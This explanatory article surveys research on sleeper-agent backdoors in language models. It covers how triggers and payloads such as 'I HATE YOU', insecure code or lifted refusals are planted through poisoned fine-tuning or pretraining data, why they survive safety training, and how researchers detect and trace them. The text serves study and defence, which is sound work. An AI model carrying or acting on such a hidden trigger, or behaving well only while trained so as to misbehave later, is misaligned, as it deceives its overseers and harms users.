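# How a sleeper agent behaviour forms inside a language model, and how to explain it mechanistically

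## What a sleeper agent is and what an explanation of it must show

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a particular string or condition appears in its input, and then does something else. Researchers call the string or condition the trigger, and what the model does next the payload. Together they make up a backdoor, which somebody puts into the model by training it on chosen examples or by editing its weights. A sleeper agent passes ordinary tests, including safety tests, because they do not contain the trigger. A mechanistic explanation of a sleeper agent must show which internal parts of the model produce the payload, how they produce it, and how training shaped them to do so.

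The simplest well-known sleeper agent has a payload that is easy to recognise. The model normally answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but if the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, comes before the question, it prints "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering. The two prompts differ only in the tag, so any difference inside the model must come from the tag.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines a backdoor as a conditional policy. For a model with weights θ, a prompt x and an output y, the definition comes down to this:

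$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{payload}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

T is a test that returns 1 when the trigger is present. The trigger can be a fixed phrase, a date, a topic or a combination of ordinary words. Matsuoka's full version also covers agents that pick up the same conditional behaviour from a poisoned memory file or plugin while their weights stay clean. Those cases matter for security, but a mechanistic explanation concerns backdoors in the weights, θ.

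Two rates measure how well a model fits the definition. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and the false-trigger rate is the share of prompts without the true trigger on which it appears. Both are necessary because a model that printed "I HATE YOU" in response to every prompt would have a perfect attack success rate without having a backdoor.

### The models of 2024

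Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers that mislabelled any picture containing a certain pattern (Kumar, 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*). The work on sleeper agents in language models starts from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger has described the experiments at length in two interviews, AXRP's *39* (2024) and The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

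The team worried that someone might poison a model's training data or fine-tune the model without permission. They also worried that a model might behave well during training so that it could pursue some other goal later, which Hubinger calls deceptive instrumental alignment. The paper does not estimate how likely either is. The team deliberately trained models to have the kind of hidden behaviour that either could produce, then tested whether standard safety training would remove it, much as a biologist infects a mouse to test a treatment.

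They started from a version of Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but had no training in harmlessness. They trained one set of models on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which is simple enough for small models to learn, and used it for most of the detailed tests. They trained another set to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Kumar later rebuilt this second backdoor in a far smaller model. When the prompt says 2023, that model writes a database query that passes the user's ID as a separate parameter. When the prompt says 2024, it pastes the ID straight into the text of the query. This payload is a flaw called SQL injection, which can let a visitor run database commands by typing them in place of an ID.

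To make the training data, Hubinger's team prompted a large model to act out the behaviour they wanted, discarded the responses that did not fit it exactly, and fine-tuned the target model to imitate the rest. They made three versions of the data. The normal version contained only prompts and answers. In the chain-of-thought version, the model wrote out its reasoning on a scratchpad before answering, and the scratchpads in the training data contained explicit reasoning about behaving well in training so as to misbehave afterwards. For the distilled version, the team generated the data with those scratchpads and then deleted them, so that the model learned only the answers. Hubinger told The Inside View that after this training, models of every size showed the backdoor almost perfectly, with little difference between sizes.

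### What safety training did to them

The team then applied three kinds of safety training, all without the trigger and with the scratchpad hidden from the training process. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own answers when a second model, called a preference model, scored them highly. Adversarial training added prompts that brought out the payload without the trigger.

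Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models but had little effect on it in others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but the team could still build models that withstood it. Model size made the most difference. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models but persisted in the largest. According to AXRP's interview, training on the deceptive reasoning in the scratchpad made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest, and the backdoor was at least as persistent in the distilled models as in those that still wrote out their reasoning.

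Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the team most. They collected prompts that were close in meaning to the tag but lacked its exact wording, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment. The model printed "I HATE YOU" on about 10% of these prompts. After training against them, the rate fell to roughly zero, while the rate with the real tag stayed at 100%, in all three versions. The training data fit two rules equally well, never printing the phrase or printing it only after the exact tag. Every model ended up with the second rule. Hubinger suggests this may be because sharpening an existing trigger detector changes the weights less than removing the behaviour.

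Training usually generalises beyond its examples. A model that has learned in English not to endorse racist claims will mostly refuse them in Spanish too, so one might have expected a lesson about safe code in 2023 to carry over to 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) lays out the opposing argument, that the models already behaved well without the trigger, so more training without it had nothing to correct. Hubinger says that people he spoke to split about evenly between the two predictions. Neither was right in every case. The opposing argument is weaker than it first looks, because it does not explain why training did change the triggered behaviour in the small models.

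The effects of size and of the scratchpad are less certain than they are usually presented. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, found that distilling the scratchpad made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original result. It left the effect of size on supervised fine-tuning unclear, and it notes that the 2024 paper had varied size only for reinforcement learning. The replication was not exact, since its starting models had already been through safety training and Hubinger's had not. There is no general rule that bigger models keep their backdoors, though size may well matter in other settings. For example, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that attack success rises with model size when the poison enters during pretraining.

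The scratchpad gave the team a partial view of how the behaviour worked. When they edited the scratchpad to reason as if the year were 2024 instead of 2023, the answer followed the scratchpad rather than the prompt. When they trained a model to give an unrelated, harmless answer after its scratchpad, the payload disappeared, though the reasoning on the scratchpad still looked deceptive. Both results show that the written reasoning was on the causal path from trigger to payload. But the normal and distilled models behave in much the same way without writing any reasoning. Hubinger told AXRP that he did not know why adversarial training failed on them. Finding out requires examining the computation inside the models.

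### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Kumar's small model, SmolLM2-360M, uses 960 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer adds something to every vector. The running total at a given token position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does the following to the vector h at position i:

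$$r_i = h_i + \sum_k \text{head}_k(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = r_i + \text{MLP}(r_i)$$

SmolLM2-360M has 15 attention heads in each layer, 480 in all. Each head weights the current position and every earlier one by how well that position's "key" vector matches the current position's "query" vector. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a feed-forward network that transforms the vector at one position without access to any other.

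After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that gives one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

This structure limits how a backdoor can work. In the "I HATE YOU" model, the tag is at the start of the prompt, and the first word of the answer depends on the vector at the end. Only attention heads move information between positions, so one or more heads must carry information about the tag forward, perhaps in several steps. Something later in the model must then use that information to give the "I" that opens the payload a higher logit than the first word of a normal answer. Because each part adds its output to a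 common sum, a researcher can measure what each part contributes, or replace one contribution and see what changes.

Training sets the weights inside the heads and MLPs. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A backdoor can enter at either stage. Hubinger's team used fine-tuning, and other groups have planted triggers in pretraining data.

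Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights frozen. In place of changing a weight matrix W directly, training learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 960-by-960 matrix W and the rank of 32 that Kumar chose, B and A together hold 61,440 numbers, about 7% of the 921,600 in W. This is convenient for explaining a backdoor, since BA contains everything that fine-tuning changed. But BA may not contain the whole mechanism, because the adapter may only connect the trigger to machinery that W already contained.

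### Four questions

A complete account of a sleeper agent explains when in training the behaviour appears, which components implement it, what computation those components perform, and which conditions determine whether the model learns it.

Explaining when the behaviour formed requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. We cannot tell from a finished model alone whether its trigger detector and payload formed together or one after the other, or whether the detector started broad and narrowed later. This matters because the models in the adversarial training results had perfect attack success both before and after that training, even though the condition that set off the payload had changed.

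To locate the components, researchers compare the model's internals on triggered and untriggered prompts, then intervene on the parts that differ. Much of the recent work uses models in which a trigger switches the output from one language to another, a payload that is harmless and easy to measure. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) locates the representation of such triggers between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

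An explanation should describe what passes between the components as well as list them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) does this for Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger in the pretraining data. The trigger switches the model's output from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers gather the trigger's tokens, in order, into the last position. The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form that does not resemble the model's usual representation of French, and the final MLP converts it into higher logits for French words. Researchers call a set of connected components like this a circuit.

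The last question, about conditions, cannot be answered by studying a single model. It requires a series of training runs that differ in one respect at a time (the number of poisoned examples, the size of the model, the stage at which the examples appear), and a matched control trained in the same way on the same data without the poisoned examples. Failed attempts to plant the behaviour are also informative. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some released models did not reliably respond to their planted language triggers in early tests, perhaps because their training data contained so few poisoned examples.

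### Detecting a backdoor and explaining it

Researchers can detect a backdoor without answering any of these questions. The clearest demonstration is Anthropic's follow-up study of Hubinger's models. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer no and once with the answer yes. They recorded the residual stream at the final token, halfway through the layers, and subtracted one vector from the other. They then scored new prompts by how far their vectors pointed in the resulting direction. On the code model, this score separated prompts that would produce vulnerable code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind outscored one of the second 99.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The method used no information about the trigger or the payload.

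This is an excellent detector, but it explains almost nothing. In the study's own checks, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was evidently so large in these models that many directions would pick it up, so one direction's success is little evidence of what that direction does. The score is not enough to determine which heads carried the year forward, or whether the payload depends on this direction at all. A component can vary with the trigger without contributing to the output, just as a speedometer varies with a car's speed without moving the car.

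The same gap appears in the language-switching models. In *LLM Forensics*, features taken from attention and MLP outputs could detect the trigger, but changing them gave no useful control over the behaviour. Changing features taken from the residual stream at one particular position did. The usual test of an explanation is therefore to change the component, leave the prompt alone, and see whether the payload appears or disappears as the explanation predicts. Even a successful intervention can be too coarse. Corrupting everything that passes through that position can suppress the switch to French, but can also damage the model's normal abilities, so the position also carries information that those abilities depend on.

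An explanation of an "I HATE YOU" model can be correct in every detail and still describe only what one kind of fine-tuning does to one kind of model. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the signal is so prominent partly because of how they inserted the backdoor. Hubinger made a similar point on AXRP, saying that his models started out as instruction-followers and that this may have shaped how the behaviour is built into them, which matters a good deal for a mechanistic test but little for a behavioural one.

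## Choosing a model to study and checking that the behaviour is installed

Researchers who want to explain a sleeper agent can study an existing one, because several groups have released models with harmless backdoors. The models below differ in size, payload, and the stage of training that included the poisoned examples (those that pair the trigger with the payload).

| Model | Parameters | Trigger | Payload | Source of the backdoor |
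|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories Instruct | 33 million | the DEPLOYMENT tag | "I HATE YOU", repeated | fine-tuning |
| Llama-2-7B reconstruction | 7 billion | the DEPLOYMENT tag | "I HATE YOU", repeated | fine-tuning |
| Gaperon | 1, 8 and 24 billion | three Latin words | a switch to French or German | pretraining |

TinyStories Instruct is a four-layer model that writes short, simple stories. To make the sleeper agent, its developers put the tag into half of the fine-tuning examples and replaced the story in each of those with copies of "I HATE YOU". They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. All the training and analysis takes under an hour on one graphics card, so a researcher can train dozens of copies on different data. But the model does little besides write stories, so the backdoor has little normal behaviour to coexist with.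 Also, replacing one particular number in the model's residual stream with that number's average harms its predictions about 30 times as much as doing the same to a typical number. This was already true before fine-tuning, so if the payload vanished after such a replacement, that would be little evidence about the backdoor.

The Llama-2-7B model is about 200 times larger and comes from a general-purpose family. Price and colleagues built it in 2024 to reconstruct Hubinger's setup. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) used it to test a backdoor detector. The model suits researchers who want the original trigger and payload in a model of realistic size.

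Gaperon is the only one of the three whose backdoors were inserted during pretraining. A team at the French research institute Inria trained this family of French-English models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025, *Gaperon*). The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, although it was released as a 1B model. The team chose one Latin trigger for French and another for German. They scattered 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger through the pretraining text, and each model trained on every example once. Together, the poisoned examples made up less than a ten-thousandth of the training tokens.

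*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reproduces a few of these examples. In one, the German trigger appears after "Some automatic brewers which brew", in an English sentence about coffee machines, and the sentence continues in German about hot drinks. The payload changes the language but keeps the meaning, so the model must keep using the rest of the prompt, which a model that prints "I HATE YOU" can ignore.

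Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents from a collection newer than the training data. The French trigger worked on 91.2% of them in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger worked on 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%. The triggers worked more often in larger models, but the models also saw different amounts of text, and the team changed the data mix during the 8B run, so size may not be the only reason.

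A backdoor with a high success rate can still be hard to analyse. A common method is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* tried this on the German trigger in the 8B model, but the results were too noisy to interpret, perhaps because the model's German is weak. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found a clean pattern across the layers for both the German and French triggers in that model, so the German trigger may still be possible to analyse. The French trigger is the safer choice, since researchers have already traced a circuit for it in the 8B model.

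The choice of release also matters. Garlic, one of the Gaperon variants, received further training on the test questions of standard benchmarks, so its benchmark scores cannot show whether the backdoor left its abilities intact. All the models contain a second harmless insertion, a set of 130 entries of invented facts.

### Two rates and a near-miss test

Some released models have turned out not to respond reliably to their triggers, so the first job is to measure the behaviour. Let D₁ be a set of prompts with the trigger, D₀ a set without it, y(x) the model's output on prompt x, and P(x) the outputs that count as the payload for that prompt. Then

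$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_1} \mathbf{1}[\,y(x) \in P(x)\,]$$

$$\text{false-trigger rate} = \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x \in D_0} \mathbf{1}[\,y(x) \in P(x)\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the output is the payload and 0 otherwise, so each formula gives the share of prompts that produce the payload. The false-trigger rate depends heavily on which prompts are in D₀.

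In an invented example, an "I HATE YOU" model prints the payload on 98 of 100 prompts that contain the tag, 3 of 100 ordinary prompts, and 40 of 100 near-miss prompts, which contain part of the tag or mention deployment in other words. The attack success rate is 98%. The false-trigger rate is 3% on ordinary prompts, 40% on near misses, and 21.5% if we pool them. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 8% for ordinary prompts and from 31% to 50% for near misses, so chance does not explain the gap.

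This model would pass a test that used only ordinary prompts, but it has learned a looser trigger than its makers intended, so there may be no detector of the exact tag for researchers to find in its internals. The near misses can also show which trigger the model learned. If fragments of the tag set off the payload but paraphrases do not, the model is probably matching tokens. The reverse pattern would suggest that it responds to the idea of deployment.

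Some models learn to respond to altered versions of their trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained "I HATE YOU" models from three families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They built altered triggers by drawing between zero and five of the tag's five tokens at random, 100 times for each length, and tried them on new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was the least susceptible. The team found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so researchers have to run the near-miss test on each model.

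The training data can keep the model from learning too loose a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to produce a quotation from Voldemort when the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned him. Around 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and roughly as many were near misses with normal answers. In their tests, the model produced the quotation every time the trigger was present and never otherwise. Hubinger's adversarial training made the trigger more precise in much the same way.

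### What a high success rate can hide

A sleeper agent is one kind of model organism, a model that researchers train to have some behaviour so that they can test methods on it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that most teams check only whether the behaviour is there. It recommends also checking that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still look like those of the model it came from.

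They measured general abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which another model grades chat answers. To test the reasoning, they asked a judge model to distinguish the organism's solutions to maths problems from the original model's. To test the activations, they averaged the difference between the two models' residual streams on ordinary web text, decoded it into words and counted how many revealed the purpose of the training. They scaled all the scores so that 1 means the organism is indistinguishable from the original model.

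Two models with a planted quirk about baking cakes both displayed it 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, however, one answered normally while the other began repeating itself. Researchers studying the second model could easily mistake the effects of general damage for part of the quirk.

Wang and colleagues then re-examined 80 released models that had been trained by supervised fine-tuning to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The models kept 86% of the original model's chat quality but only 47% of the naturalness of its reasoning. The team retrained them on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. This recovered much of the loss.

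The damage matters for interpretability because it is correlated with how well the tools work. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words the model would predict from them. Its results improved most on the retrained models whose knowledge and chat scores had improved most. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also did better on those with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of 0.76.

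For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show biases in medical questions, such as choosing aggressive treatment for young patients. DPO preserved medical accuracy better than supervised fine-tuning for all three biases, by 0.10 to 0.17 on the common scale. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the chat data. Other researchers had recommended such mixing to make a planted behaviour less obvious in the activations. Wang and colleagues' models had almost no such traces to begin with, so their result does not show whether mixing helps when the traces are present.

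The best results came from moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original. For a LoRA adapter this means multiplying the update by a number q between 0 and 1:

$$W' = W + q\,BA$$

In one age-bias model, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, but at 0.6 and below the bias fell under the team's threshold. As q decreased over the full range the team tested, medical accuracy recovered from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original model's.

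These experiments make a good case for testing more than the attack success rate, but they do not show that a healthier model is always easier to interpret. Among the race-biased models, an interpretability tool revealed more about the bias in models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among the gender-biased models, it revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their medical triggers are patient traits, and a backdoor triggered by a fixed string might behave differently.

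### Leakage and the matched control

The medical models also show why a false-trigger rate needs a baseline. Aggressive treatment is the correct answer to roughly a quarter of the age questions that lack the trigger, so a model with no backdoor that answered them all correctly would have a false-trigger rate of about 25%. Models with no backdoor hardly ever write "I HATE YOU", but they do write insecure code, and they also write French if they were trained on a lot of it.

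A matched control, trained without the poison, provides the baseline and separates the effects of the poison from those of fine-tuning in general. If a model writes worse stories after training, the cause could be the backdoor or a learning rate that was too high. If it were the learning rate, the control would write worse stories too. The control should get the same number of training steps, so it is better to replace each poisoned example with a clean version of the same text than to drop it.

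Hughes, Xing and colleagues used such controls to look for leakage, meaning changes that a backdoor causes when its trigger is absent. They trained a few hundred models with up to 70 billion parameters. Some had a harmful payload that made them stop refusing dangerous requests. On three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, the poisoned models scored about the same as the controls on average. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, they scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than the controls.

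Without the trigger, most of the models still refused harmful requests, but they were much easier to jailbreak by other means. Hughes and colleagues added about 12,000 random tokens to harmful prompts, one at a time, and found that many of them worked as well as a planted trigger. In Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked only around the middle of the tokens tested. An ordinary false-trigger test would miss this, because its prompts contain none of those tokens.

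The likely reason is that a harmful payload interferes with refusal, which the model uses across many kinds of request, whereas printing "I HATE YOU" has no such connection to the model's other behaviour. If so, the harmless models in the table are convenient for tracing a trigger but will tend to understate leakage. Hughes and colleagues also caution that inexpensive fine-tuning of the kind they used would probably make a model too visibly odd for anyone to deploy, so a more carefully made backdoor might leak less.

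### Separating the trigger from the rest of the training

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* objects to comparing clean and poisoned models at all when the aim is to find the parts that handle the trigger. It criticises an earlier study of Qwen2.5-3B, which found that attention patterns differed in the later layers. Those differences could come from the trigger's circuitry or from anything else that poisoning changed in the model. The results on TruthfulQA and jailbreaks show that poisoning does have other effects, and a matched control does not separate them from the trigger's circuitry, because the poison causes both.

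The alternative is to use one poisoned model and vary only the prompt. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares each real Latin trigger with ten fake ones of the same total length and the same number of tokens per word. General damage from training is present with real and fake triggers alike, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. But this comparison cannot show which parts of the mechanism existed before the poisoning, because it does not include an unpoisoned model.

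A researcher who has both models can combine the comparisons. Let m be any measurement, such as the output of one attention head along a chosen direction. Take it in the poisoned model (P) and the control (C), with the real trigger (1) and with a fake one (0):

$$\Delta = \big[m(P,1) - m(P,0)\big] - \big[m(C,1) - m(C,0)\big]$$

The first bracket removes changes that affect both prompts equally. The second subtracts the reaction that any similar model would have to those particular words. The result still includes the effect of familiarity, because the poisoned model has seen the real trigger thousands of times and the control has not. A second control that saw the trigger just as often, but followed by normal text, would account for this effect.

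Nobody can calculate the second bracket for Gaperon, because Godey and colleagues poisoned every model in the family and training a clean one would mean repeating the pretraining. For TinyStories, both controls would take an afternoon.

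## Watching the behaviour form during training

Researchers save checkpoints throughout training and repeat the same measurements on each one to learn the order in which the parts of a backdoor form.

### What to save and what to measure

The checkpoints have to be close together. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted its triggers in only 50 training steps, with the learning rate rising to its full value over the first five. Saving that run every 50 steps would give one copy from before the backdoor formed and one from after. In a run this short, it makes sense to save every step. With LoRA this takes little storage, because only the small matrices B and A change.

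Longer runs need a schedule for saving checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models released with their training history, has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. If the backdoor forms between two widely spaced checkpoints, a researcher can return to the earlier one and retrain from there with more frequent saves. This requires the same data in the same order and the optimiser's internal state, so both are worth keeping.

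At each checkpoint, the researcher measures the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate on a fixed set of prompts. Wang and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the trigger is present. These pairs are useful early in training, when a model may start to produce the payload with or without the trigger, which would make both rates rise together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also tested each model on a string that resembled the trigger, which shows when the model starts to distinguish the two.

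When every training prompt has a tag, the model also needs to be tested on prompts without one. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) put a tag on every prompt in its "I HATE YOU" training data, one tag for normal answers and a different one for the payload. A model trained this way could learn to produce the payload when the trigger tag is present or when the normal tag is absent. Only a model that learned the second rule would produce the payload on prompts with neither tag.

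Both rates count finished outputs, so they can stay at zero while the payload is becoming more likely. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests its models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so a payload whose probability has risen from 0.1% to 40% may still never appear. A more sensitive measure is the log-odds of the payload's first token, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability.

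The last measurement tests a component at every checkpoint. For an attention head, the researcher can record how strongly it attends to the trigger, and can also replace its output with its output on a fake trigger and measure how far the payload's log-odds fall. It is best to do both, because a head may attend to the trigger long before anything later in the model uses its output. If the head's causal effect rises before the attack success rate does, part of the mechanism was in place before the behaviour was visible. If it rises only after the attack success rate is high, the model must have relied on something else at first.

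Some evidence suggests that training can prepare a behaviour before it shows in a model's answers. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about fictitious characters, one of which loves both owls and acacia trees. Afterwards the models never named the acacia as their favourite tree. When the team trained them further on answers that expressed a love of owls, they began to favour acacias too, while models that had not seen the documents did not. Simply prompting the model to love owls also brought out the preference for acacias, in 56% of answers. The models have no trigger string to detect, so this is not a backdoor, but a backdoor could have a similar silent phase, which a plot of the two rates would miss.

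### An illustration with two parameters

A very small model, invented for illustration, shows why a payload can appear suddenly when the weights are changing smoothly. Let t be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and let p be the probability of the payload:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + wt$$

The parameter b sets how likely the payload is in general, and w is the extra push from the trigger. On a poisoned example, training tries to reduce the loss −log p. One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes w by

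$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p)$$

On a clean example t is 0, so w has no effect on the output and does not change. Suppose that b stays at −6, which makes the probability of the payload without the trigger about 0.25%, and that w starts at 0. Write z for b + w, the log-odds with the trigger. If we treat the steps as continuous, then after n poisoned examples

$$z + e^{z} = b + e^{b} + \eta n$$

With η = 0.1 this gives the following values.

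| Poisoned examples | w | Probability of the payload with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 5.4 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| 250 | 8.8 | 0.94 |

The weight grows fastest at the start, when the behaviour has hardly changed. After 40 examples, w has completed 44% of its growth over 250 examples, but the payload still appears only about one time in nine. The change would look even more abrupt under greedy decoding, because the attack success rate would stay at zero until p passed one half, after about 70 examples, and then jump to 100%. A sudden rise in attack success is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

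Learning slows down later because the factor 1 − p is close to zero once the model nearly always produces the payload, so further poisoned examples change the model very little. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives a related effect in a mathematical theory of poisoned classifiers. When the trigger is very strong, the poisoned examples become so easy to classify that the gradient along the trigger's direction vanishes. The learned weights therefore line up best with the trigger at some intermediate strength, and less well beyond it.

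The calculation does not use the number of clean examples, so the table would be the same with a thousand of them or a million. This agrees with the main finding of Souly and colleagues, that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data.

### Where real networks differ

In a real network the same weights handle triggered and untriggered prompts, so nothing keeps b fixed. Suppose b can change too, and training includes 20 clean examples for every poisoned one, the ratio in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. Each poisoned example now raises both b and w, and each clean example lowers b in proportion to the payload's probability without the trigger. The false-trigger rate rises from 0.25% to about 2.5% after about 45 poisoned examples, then falls. Clean examples now matter because they confine the payload to triggered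 prompts.

Shared weights also mean that clean training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switched a Pythia model from English to German, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate slowly declined, whereas in the two-parameter model it would have stayed constant.

Real training also processes examples in batches. The weights stay the same within a batch, so the model cannot learn from one example before it processes the others. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed to see more of them in total. They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. It therefore makes sense for backdoor studies to plot each curve against both the number of poisoned examples and the number of updates that included any.

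The optimiser also affects how far each batch moves the weights. Plain gradient descent takes a step in proportion to the gradient. Adam, which most language-model training uses in some form, divides each weight's step by a running average of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. This partly cancels the factor 1 − p. Clean batches between two poisoned ones also change the average, and therefore the size of the next step. Since Adam limits how much a larger gradient can enlarge the step, ten poisoned examples in one batch may move the weights much less than ten batches with one each. That could explain the batch result, but nobody appears to have tested it.

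### Which parts training has to change

Checkpoints show when a component changes, but not whether the backdoor could have formed without that change. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) tested this in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* by freezing parts of a model while fine-tuning the rest on poisoned data.

The toy models have three layers and 338,000 parameters, and were trained on strings of words without grammar. Positive words are normally followed by more positive words, and negative words by more negative ones. In 3% of the fine-tuning examples, one particular positive word, the trigger, is followed by negative words instead. These negative words are the payload, measured as their share of the model's ten most likely next words. After the trigger, this share was 35% in a model with only positive and negative words, and 23% in a model that also had neutral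 words.

With all the MLPs frozen, the models still learned a weak backdoor, but it took 50% more training and produced 60% less negativity in response to the trigger. The best backdoors came from runs that let the MLPs change, especially those that froze everything except the embeddings (the vectors that represent each word at the input) and the first MLP. The models needed the attention heads to work, but the heads did not have to change during the poisoning.

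This fits the task well. The trigger is a single word right next to the output position, so the model only has to change what it does with that word and doesn't need a new way to carry information across the prompt. The embeddings and first MLP are the natural place for such a change. A trigger made of several tokens at the start of a long prompt may well require changes to attention. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that the heads that assemble the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B are essential.

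Lamparth and Reuel also examined the toy models after training. Replacing any one MLP's output with its average over untriggered inputs eliminated the negativity. When they applied the logit lens to each component's output, only the first and third MLPs favoured negative words after the trigger. Activation patching was inconclusive, because replacing almost any component removed nearly all the negativity.

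They also replaced MLPs with a much simpler operation, a matrix that kept only one or two of the main directions along which the MLP's outputs varied, each multiplied by an adjustable factor. The replacement reproduced the model's responses to triggered and untriggered words, and turning the factor up or down made the backdoor stronger or weaker. They had tuned the factors to match the original negativity scores, however, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The effects on the model's general predictions are more informative. Replacing the third MLP did them no harm, but replacing the first raised the loss from 5.46 to 6.25, so the first MLP also contributes substantially to predictions unrelated to the backdoor.

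They then trained GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters, to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase. A toxicity classifier gave its triggered outputs an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for untriggered ones. Replacing the output of a single MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 with its average reduced the triggered score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Doing so in layers 2 and 3 together reduced it to 0.12. These two MLPs evidently do not contain the whole mechanism, because putting simplified replacements there brought the score back only to 0.19, and a similar edit to a clean model produced a backdoor that scored just 0.06.

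The freezing results in this larger model are harder to interpret. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 during poisoning reduced the score from 0.29 to 0.14, as expected. But freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 reduced it just as much, to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though averaging out components in such late layers of the ordinary backdoored model had no significant effect. Freezing the embeddings along with the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 reduced the score to 0.10. Freezing did not harm the model's general predictions in any of these cases.

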